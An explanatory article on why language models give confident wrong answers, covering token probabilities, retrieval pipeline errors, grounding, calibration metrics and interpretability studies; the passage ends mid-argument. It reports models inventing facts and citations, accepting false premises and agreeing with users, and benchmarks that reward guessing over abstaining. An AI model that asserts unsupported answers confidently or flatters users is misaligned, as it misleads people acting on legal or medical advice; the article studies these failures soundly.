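# Why language models give confident wrong answers in ambiguous, high-stakes settings, even with retrieval

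## What language models predict, what retrieval adds, and how confident errors are measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and millions of people ask them questions, including about their legal rights and symptoms. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer usually reads just like a true one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible statement that is false or lacks the support it claims to have. Studies define the term differently, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the study's definition.

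The main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. RAG reduces factual errors, but models still make confident mistakes, which do the most harm in law and medicine, where people act on what they read. These mistakes persist because of how a model generates each word and how retrieved passages affect that process.

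### One token at a time

Language models read and produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, which is called the context. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the context is "So long and thanks for", and the probability of the next token is 44% for "all", 33% for "the", 15% for "your" and 8% for "that". A program picks one token and adds it to the context, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" is 77%. Models answer questions the same way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", the token "Charles" has a high probability, and once "Charles" is added, so does "Darwin".

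The probabilities come from training. First, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the right token more likely. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without documents. Post-training then uses example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions to shape how the model responds. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, also one token at a time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that an early mistake in this reasoning often carries through to the final answer.

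Take an invented case. A tenant asks how long she has to sue her former landlord, and the model has so far produced "You must file the claim within". Inside the network every candidate token has a raw score. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the numbers might look like this:

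| Next token | Raw score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two | 2.0 | 34% |
| three | 1.8 | 28% |
| six | 1.4 | 19% |
| four | 0.9 | 11% |
| one | 0.5 | 8% |

(*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for "The dog chased", where "cat" gets 66%, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%.)

The program that picks the token can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls the first a greedy decoder and the second a sampling decoder. Under greedy decoding, the tenant reads "two" every time she asks, so getting the same answer five times gives her no more evidence than getting it once. Under sampling, she reads "two" about a third of the time. Developers can also change the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax. At a temperature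 of 0.5, the probability of "two" rises from 34% to 47%, even though the model has no new information about the law.

Once "two" is in the context, the model is nearly certain to add "years" and a full stop. The tenant sees "You must file the claim within two years." The model had put two thirds of the probability on other numbers, but the sentence doesn't show that. If the model then advises her when to see a lawyer, it will generate that advice with "two years" in the context.

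The 34% is a probability about text, not the chance that the legal limit is two years. Some of the spread may come from different wordings of one answer ("two years", "24 months"), some from states having different limits, and some from thin training data on tenancy law. The number alone is not enough to separate these causes.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval changes a model's context but not its weights. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, compares this to taking an open-book exam. Suppose the system finds a provision that gives parties to a written lease six years to sue, and places it before the question. The probability of "six" might rise from 19% to 97%. But if the tenant had only an oral lease, and a shorter limit applies to those, the passage has turned a weak preference for a wrong answer into a strong one.

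*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under its present name, using a model that drew on 21 million hundred-word passages from Wikipedia. Current systems have more steps, and errors can enter at each one. For *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those companies run and traced its wrong answers to the steps that caused them. Most of those answers were about company, court and hospital records.

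The system begins by splitting documents into passages, and a split in the wrong place loses information. One document reported that Sunrise Holidays had introduced an online booking platform in April 2019, then praised "this user-friendly platform" in a separate sentence. The system split the document between the two sentences and answered that the source did not specify the platform.

The next step is indexing, in which a second model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts passages with similar meanings close together. The embedding can't capture information that is missing from the passage. For example, one passage explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, but the country's name, the Philippines, appeared elsewhere. When a user asked why the Philippines gets so many typhoons, the passage scored as barely relevant.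 Leung and colleagues attribute this to splitting the document into passages, although the problem only becomes visible in the index. An index can also become outdated. If a legislature amends a statute, the old text stays in the index until someone rebuilds it.

The system turns the question into an embedding and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are nearest. These passages are similar in meaning to the question, but they aren't always relevant. When asked about the financing of two companies, one system retrieved passages about only one of them, and its answer presented that company's $200 million purchase of a studio as fundraising. Retrieval is harder in law, Magesh and colleagues explain, because a passage with the right wording may come from the wrong jurisdiction or decade.

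A ranking model then reorders the fetched passages and keeps the few it ranks highest. In one test question, the system had to compare two defendants' sentences, and the search had found that H. Price got eight years and G. Torres got four. The ranking model placed the passage on Price below the cut-off. The system answered that Torres had the longer sentence and remarked that the context did not mention Price's.

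The retrieval system puts the passages it selects into the context next to the question, including irrelevant ones. In one case, a user asked which stock exchange a company named Retail Emporium trades on. The documents did not contain the answer, but some high-ranking passages mentioned New York, and the system replied "The New York Stock Exchange."

Finally, the model generates the answer, and it can make mistakes even when it has the retrieved passages. In one example, the model was asked how much money a company called Green Fields raised in December 2018. The passages described the company's year but did not mention fundraising. The model answered that Green Fields raised no funds that month, when it should have abstained, either by declining to answer or by saying that the information was insufficient.

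On 3,108 English questions, the pipeline gave 832 wrong answers, or 27%. An automatic classifier attributed 239 of them to splitting, 262 to search, 59 to ranking and 272 to generation. Outright fabrication, which most people picture when they hear "hallucination", accounted for only 34, while misreadings of retrieved text accounted for 178. These proportions are rough because the classifier matched human annotators on the responsible step only 58% of the time and attributed errors to generation more often than they did.

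When Leung and colleagues changed the splitting method and passed more passages to the model, errors from the steps before generation fell from 560 to 246. Errors in generation rose from 272 to 288, presumably because some questions that used to fail early now reached the last step and failed there. The changes made the system considerably more accurate, but they did not make the model better at using the passages it received.

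### Correct and grounded

An answer with a source attached can fail in two independent ways. It is correct if it is true and addresses the question. It is grounded if the source that it cites, or that the system supplied, supports it. All four combinations occur:

| | Grounded | Not grounded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct** | The US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which held exactly that | The same statement, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |
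| **Incorrect** | The "undue burden" test governs abortion restrictions, citing a real opinion that describes the test; the Supreme Court had since overruled it | A summary of hospital records reports a history of Parkinson's disease that the records do not contain |

Leung and colleagues' pipeline produced the Parkinson's answer. The other three come from Magesh and colleagues, who wrote the two marriage answers to illustrate their categories and got the abortion answer from LexisNexis's research tool. They call an answer misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support it, as with *Miranda*, and ungrounded if it cites nothing for its key claims. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded, so every cell except the top left is a hallucination.

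The table, including its bottom-left cell, follows the general usage in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues use the word as a lawyer would, for answers that rest on the law in force, so they assess grounding only when the answer is correct. The abortion answer is dangerous under either usage, because a user who clicks on the citation finds a real case, still standing, that roughly matches what the tool said.

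A correct answer can still be ungrounded. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which scores correctness and support separately, describes reciting a remembered fact as the very failure that retrieval systems exist to prevent. A matching citation doesn't establish where an answer came from, because a model can answer from parametric knowledge and then append a source that happens to match (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026). Such an answer is grounded by the definition above, since the source supports the claim, even though the document played no part in producing it. This becomes a problem when the document changes and the model still gives the old answer.

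### Calibration

If two models are each right 90% of the time but only one expresses low confidence in most of its wrong answers, that one can be much more useful, because its users know which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use this comparison to introduce calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

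The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*. Suppose a model gives ten answers, half of them with 90% confidence and half with 60%:

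| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The example also shows some weaknesses of ECE. If all ten answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE drops to 0.05. The choice of bins can therefore make a model look good or bad. ECE also adds up overconfidence (the top row) and underconfidence (the bottom row) without distinguishing them. Finally, a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

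AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For the ten answers above, it is 0.38, worse than the 0.5 that random confidence scores would give on average, because the model was more often right when it was less confident.

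For high-stakes uses, a cruder measure is often more informative. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical questions, reports the share of all answers that are both wrong and above a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 80%, two of the ten answers in the example meet both conditions, a rate of 20%. This measure counts only the errors readers are most likely to miss, but it depends on the threshold the evaluator chooses.

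### Three kinds of confidence

All these measures need a confidence figure for each answer. An evaluator can use the probability that the model assigned to the answer's tokens, or ask the model for a percentage, which it generates like any other text. The answer's wording also signals confidence. For example, "You must file within two years" sounds surer than "I believe the limit may be two years". The tenant sees only the wording, unless she asks for a percentage.

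The three can differ widely. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave models 500 multiple-choice medical questions after replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, stated an average confidence of 97%, but the options it picked had an average token probability of 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random choice among four. GPT-4o, also from 2024, stated an average confidence of 86%, and the options it picked had an average token probability of 88%, although none of the medical options was right. Token probability can therefore be as inflated as stated confidence.

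*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 small open models, of 1 to 32 billion parameters, in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probability was the best-calibrated confidence signal, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, hedged wording, and stated percentages. The average ECE of token probability was 0.11 when the models only had to choose an option. When some of the mid-sized models answered freely, without options, it was 0.54, slightly worse than the 0.49 for hedged wording.

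The tenant's answer shows why free text causes this problem. "You must file the claim within two years." has nine tokens, counting the full stop. If "two" has a probability of 34% and each of the other eight has 95%, the average is 88%. That average almost entirely reflects predictable grammar, and the one token that matters to her has little effect on it.

Results also vary with language and measurement method. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability on a knowledge test in African languages, but practically no difference between the two in English. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that changing the measurement procedure can reverse which signal looks better, even for identical answers, which may explain why earlier comparisons disagree. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete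 without specifying which confidence signal was measured.

The confidence that wording conveys also depends on the reader. Terranova and colleagues asked people to mark the range of confidence that a hedged sentence conveyed to them. English speakers marked ranges that averaged 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned more confidence to very tentative phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers assigned less to emphatic ones.

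There is little public data on the calibration of the strongest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the developers' reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures. Outsiders can ask such models to state their confidence as a percentage, but they often cannot see the token probabilities. Tahermazandarani and colleagues, for example, could not get them for GPT-5.

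### Ambiguity and the cost of being wrong

A spread like 34, 28 and 19% may mean that the model lacks a fact, or that the question has several right answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates ambiguity in the question from ambiguity in the evidence. Suppose a user asks what sport Mia plays, and the documents mention a Mia in New York who plays basketball and a Mia in California who plays volleyball. The evidence is clear, but the question doesn't specify which Mia, so a good answer gives both sports or asks which Mia the user means. If a user asks what country Ali lives in, and the only document says he lives in Paris, the ambiguity is in the evidence, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient, meaning that it contained enough information for a definitive answer.

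The tenant's question is ambiguous because she named neither her state nor the type of lease, and retrieving more documents will not fix that. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class ambiguity in the input as irreducible uncertainty and recommend abstention. They class missing knowledge as reducible uncertainty and recommend retrieval or more training. Calling ambiguity irreducible is too pessimistic in a conversation, because asking the tenant one question could remove it. However, Jurafsky and Martin cite research from 2024 in which models tended to avoid such questions and made wrong assumptions about what the user wanted.

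Whether a model should answer, ask or abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Here, a setting is high-stakes if a wrong answer does far more harm than an abstention. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, then answering with a probability *p* of being right has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If a wrong answer is as bad as a correct answer is good (*c* = 1), the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad (*c* = 9), the threshold is 90%. If the tenant misses her deadline, she loses the whole claim, whereas "I can't tell without knowing your state" delays her by a minute. Many tests score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

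The rule works only if confidence is calibrated. In the ten-answer example, the five answers with 90% confidence were right 60% of the time. A system that trusted the 90% figure would have accepted all five at a threshold of 85%.

A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless, so *Teaching Nemotron Greek* reports both how often a model declines questions that are unanswerable from the documents and how often it declines answerable ones.

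## Predicting text and understanding it

One popular explanation for confident errors is that a language model only predicts the next word and understands nothing of what it writes. On this view, that alone explains a wrong answer about a tenancy deadline. Bender and Koller (2020) gave a careful academic version of this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

### The argument from form

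Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a link between form and something outside language, and write it as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent (what a speaker wants to get across by using it). Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. A system trained only on text receives many expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which pairs belong to *M*, however much text it gets.

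They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

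Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can send "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did after similar messages. A may well accept this, because she assumes that the sender means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus fails, because no earlier exchange contains the answer.

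The catapult reply is the part most like a confident error. A tenant who reads "You must file the claim within two years" assumes, as A does, that it comes from someone who has considered her case.

In a second thought experiment, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without seeing any of them run, and is then asked to execute one. Bender and Koller admit that the test looks unfair, but say that this is their point, because the code alone doesn't contain the information about how to execute it. Colleagues objected that GitHub also holds unit tests, short programs that pair an input with the output it should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to interpret these would have "partial grounding". This is a large concession, because a unit test is also text. Ordinary writing has similar material, such as case reports that pair symptoms with diagnoses and court judgments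 that pair facts with outcomes.

The argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt systems that also learn from photos or from labelled relations between sentences. Many of today's commercial models train on images, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

Bender and Koller would accept success at tasks that connect words to things outside the text, such as picking out the object a word refers to, as evidence of understanding. They are less willing to accept success at tasks within language. For example, translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples, might one day match systems that had such examples. They write that this would seem to contradict them, but that they would then conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.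 Anyone who reasons this way can say that almost any success didn't require understanding, so the argument is more about how to use the word "understand" than about which answers will be wrong.

### What a model can learn from prediction

The opposing view is that predicting text well can require an internal model of whatever the text describes. For example, knowing which state Dallas is in helps a language model complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The best evidence for this view would be internal states that represent things in the world and that change the output appropriately when a researcher alters them. Shortcuts, such as a memorised sentence that stops working when the wording changes, would be evidence against it.

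In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a second network that imitates parts of the model using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features activated which others, and checked the results by altering the original model.

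In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the probability of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This wouldn't have happened if the model were only reciting a memorised sentence about Dallas, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

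Although the model produces one token at a time, it also prepared words well before it produced them. After it was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers found planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined.

These are hand-picked successes. The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the results show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The results also wouldn't persuade Bender and Koller, because the Texas features connect to other features, not to Texas itself. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the opposing view by comparing models to people, who also solve many practical problems from experience they may never have put into words.

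Users need an internal model that is good enough to give the right answer in cases the training text didn't cover. The philosophical gap between predicting text and understanding it makes no difference to someone who needs the capital of Texas.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking models to define a concept and then use it. They reasoned that exams work for people because human misunderstandings are consistent. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. They call a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having the right concept a "keystone". A model that answers the keystone correctly but has the concept wrong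 has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. The error rates below count only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

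| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 27% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a score of 0.55 for classification, which is twice the error rate, so guessing between yes and no would score 1. The models did much better than guessing, but far worse than the definitions they gave would suggest.

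Another test measured consistency by having each model produce an example or non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out reasoning before it answers, did so in 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so agreement among a model's repeated answers is weak evidence that they are correct.

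The study has two main weaknesses. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. Some of the answers counted as correct were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post displays a particular bias. All the models date from before mid-2025, so the rates describe only older models.

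The distinction between defining and applying still matters with retrieval, because a retrieved passage usually supplies the rule, but the model has to apply it. In the tenant's case, a passage could state that the six-year limit covers only written leases, and the model could still apply that limit to her oral lease.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Other errors begin when a model answers a question it should have declined. Lindsey and colleagues traced one way this happens. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format and with no particular athlete in mind. The model guessed "Pickleball" because sentences like this normally end with a sport. When they asked about Batkin in the chat format, the model said it couldn't find a record of him.

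The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates them, so the model tends to decline by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that tendency. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known entities, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

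The trouble arises with names that fall between Batkin and Jordan. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's own authors, it declined. The mechanism seems to work like this:

1. The question activates the "can't answer" features, as almost any question would.
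2. Karpathy's name activates some of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's does.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features. They respond to the familiar name, whether or not the model can recall any of his papers.
4. With the tendency to decline suppressed, the model has to produce a title. It has stored that Karpathy works on deep learning, so a well-known deep learning paper is a likely continuation.
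5. The finished sentence reads the same as it would if the model had recalled a real paper by Karpathy.

When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model eventually declined to answer. But the explanation is incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan.

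Earlier work on other models broadly supports this. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small models from Google's Gemma 2 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Across all four kinds of entity, they found features that responded almost exclusively to known entities and others that responded almost exclusively to unknown ones. For example, one responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

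The researchers then asked the smallest Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer nearly all of them when they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, and far fewer when they removed that feature's influence from the weights. The features came from the model before post-training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that a model learns to detect familiar names while predicting text, and that post-training then teaches it to use this ability when declining to answer.

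A model's familiarity with a subject is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the two separately in four small Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Even the smallest model's internal activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. But when each model described 42 famous athletes five times each, the smallest described none of them correctly all five times, and the largest described 19. More lenient marking raised these figures to 6 and 33. The smaller models mostly identified the person correctly but invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

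Brzezinka also collected answers about obscure and invented athletes. Across 2,520 answers in total, the models refused twice and hedged once. They had a signal that distinguished unfamiliar names, but it almost never led them to decline to answer.

Larger models also fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that led up to it in the original article. By that test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. A fact counted as recalled only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which reversed the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which band played its first gig there. Without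 written-out reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 25 to 33% of the facts. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

### A signal that is present but too weak

If a model's internal activity reflects that a question is unanswerable, it is worth asking why the model answers anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before each answer began, they took the raw score of the most likely token that would start an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would start a refusal:

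Δ = z(best answering token) − z(best declining token)

A positive Δ means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so after softmax the best answering token was about 26 times as likely as the best declining one (*e*^3.25 ≈ 26).

Across the ten models, Δ was positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions (range 11–41%). These included questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, so the problem isn't limited to answers from memory. Yet Δ was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81), so the models had information about answerability but didn't use it well enough.

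Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones counteracted them, often too weakly. A small classifier that used the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did.

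The order differs from that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining was the default and familiarity overrode it. The two studies used different methods on models from different developers, so there may be no single circuit for this decision. In both, however, a tendency to answer competes with a tendency to decline, and the model can answer without the facts to support it.

Evidence also suggests that the tendency to answer is part of a broader tendency to go along with the prompt. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying a set of neurons associated with hallucination made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context and agree with the user. These neurons were already present before post-training.

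### Major theorems and easy questions

"It only predicts the next word" is therefore a weak explanation of errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from next-token prediction, and it correctly named Jordan's sport, declined to name Batkin's, and credited Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. The explanation applies equally to all three responses, so users can't tell from it whether to expect a right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal.

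Models also now prove major open theorems, which would be impossible if predicting tokens ruled out sustained, correct reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

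A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof is a kind of form, and that training on checkable problems provides grounding much as unit tests do. Both points are fair, but anyone who makes them concedes that a system that produces one token at a time can reason correctly about very hard problems. The training objective alone therefore doesn't explain why such a system gets easier questions wrong.

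This is partly because a research team can use a proof checker to discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works. The tenant gets one answer and has no similar tool to check it, so she needs a model that is right every time.

Kelly and colleagues at Google measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each repeating the same task with different names, order or layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without search or other tools.

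The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With five correct answers out of six, that is 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of the four questions' chances, so one wrong answer in 24 reduces it from 100% to 33%.

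The five best models got 96 to 98% of single answers right, but averaged only 86% on the family score. The table shows the models with the highest and lowest family scores among those five.

| Requirement | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer correct | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| Four answers to the same question all correct | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Four answers to each of four related questions all correct | 92.4% | 80.5% |

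Scores inevitably fall somewhat when the requirement gets stricter. If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on each try, it would succeed on all 16 tries only 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because the failures are concentrated on certain questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, is wrong almost every time on about 2% of the questions, so repeating a question seldom exposes the error, and asking a slightly different one exposes more errors.

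Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary use. Mistakes in reading images also account for 73% of the wrong answers, and those mistakes matter less for a legal question in plain text. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. Individual human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on the variations. When a question from the initial pool asked about an event that never happened, three of four volunteers named a real treaty.

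Which questions the models got wrong is more informative than how many. They often found the kinds of question that were hardest for people, such as logical deduction, among the easiest, but struggled with counting objects, which people found easy. This supports the potemkin study's reasoning that a human exam is a reliable test of a model only if the model's weaknesses resemble a person's. The study's error rates are out of date, but the weaknesses of current models often don't resemble a person's.

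In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. Wrong answers seldom included a warning. When they failed, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so it isn't clear whether a hedge from any of these models signals an error.

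### Uneven competence, imperfect recognition of limits

The evidence supports the view that models are highly competent, but unevenly so, in ways that people find hard to predict, and that they are imperfect at recognising the limits of their competence. This is a narrower claim than saying they don't understand text. It explains how a model can state a rule correctly and misapply it, or identify a footballer and invent his trophies. It also suggests that a question about a little-known detail of a famous statute or a common drug may be riskier than one about an obscure subject, because the subject is familiar enough for the model to answer but the detail is hard to recall.

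The claim treats knowledge and the recognition of its limits as separate abilities, though it doesn't explain why models lean towards answering, which depends partly on what training rewards. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that separation directly in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They trained seven small and mid-sized models on additional facts. They also asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly, and compared its judgement with the answer it gave.

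All seven models became more accurate, but in six of them the judgement became less reliable. It fell most in Qwen2.5-3B, from an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.52, little better than chance, while the model's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%. When the researchers trained the judgement as well, its AUROC rose to 0.79 and the model kept nearly all its gain in accuracy.

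## Why guessing is rewarded in training and testing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general theory of why models guess when they could abstain. According to the theory, learning to predict text makes some false statements unavoidable in a base model (a model before post-training), and tests that mark answers only as right or wrong then give developers a reason to let models keep guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on newer models.

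### Generating statements and judging them

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base model would do poorly at judging whether a given statement is true, it must also make errors when generating statements.

The judge faces a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement it might generate. If that probability is above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the statement counts as valid. The bound is:

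err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

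Suppose a collection of text contains only the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and a model trains on 1,600 sentences picked from it at random. Some people appear several times, and about 200 never appear. The model learns the other 800 birthdays. It has no information about the birthday of each of the 200 missing people, so it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates.

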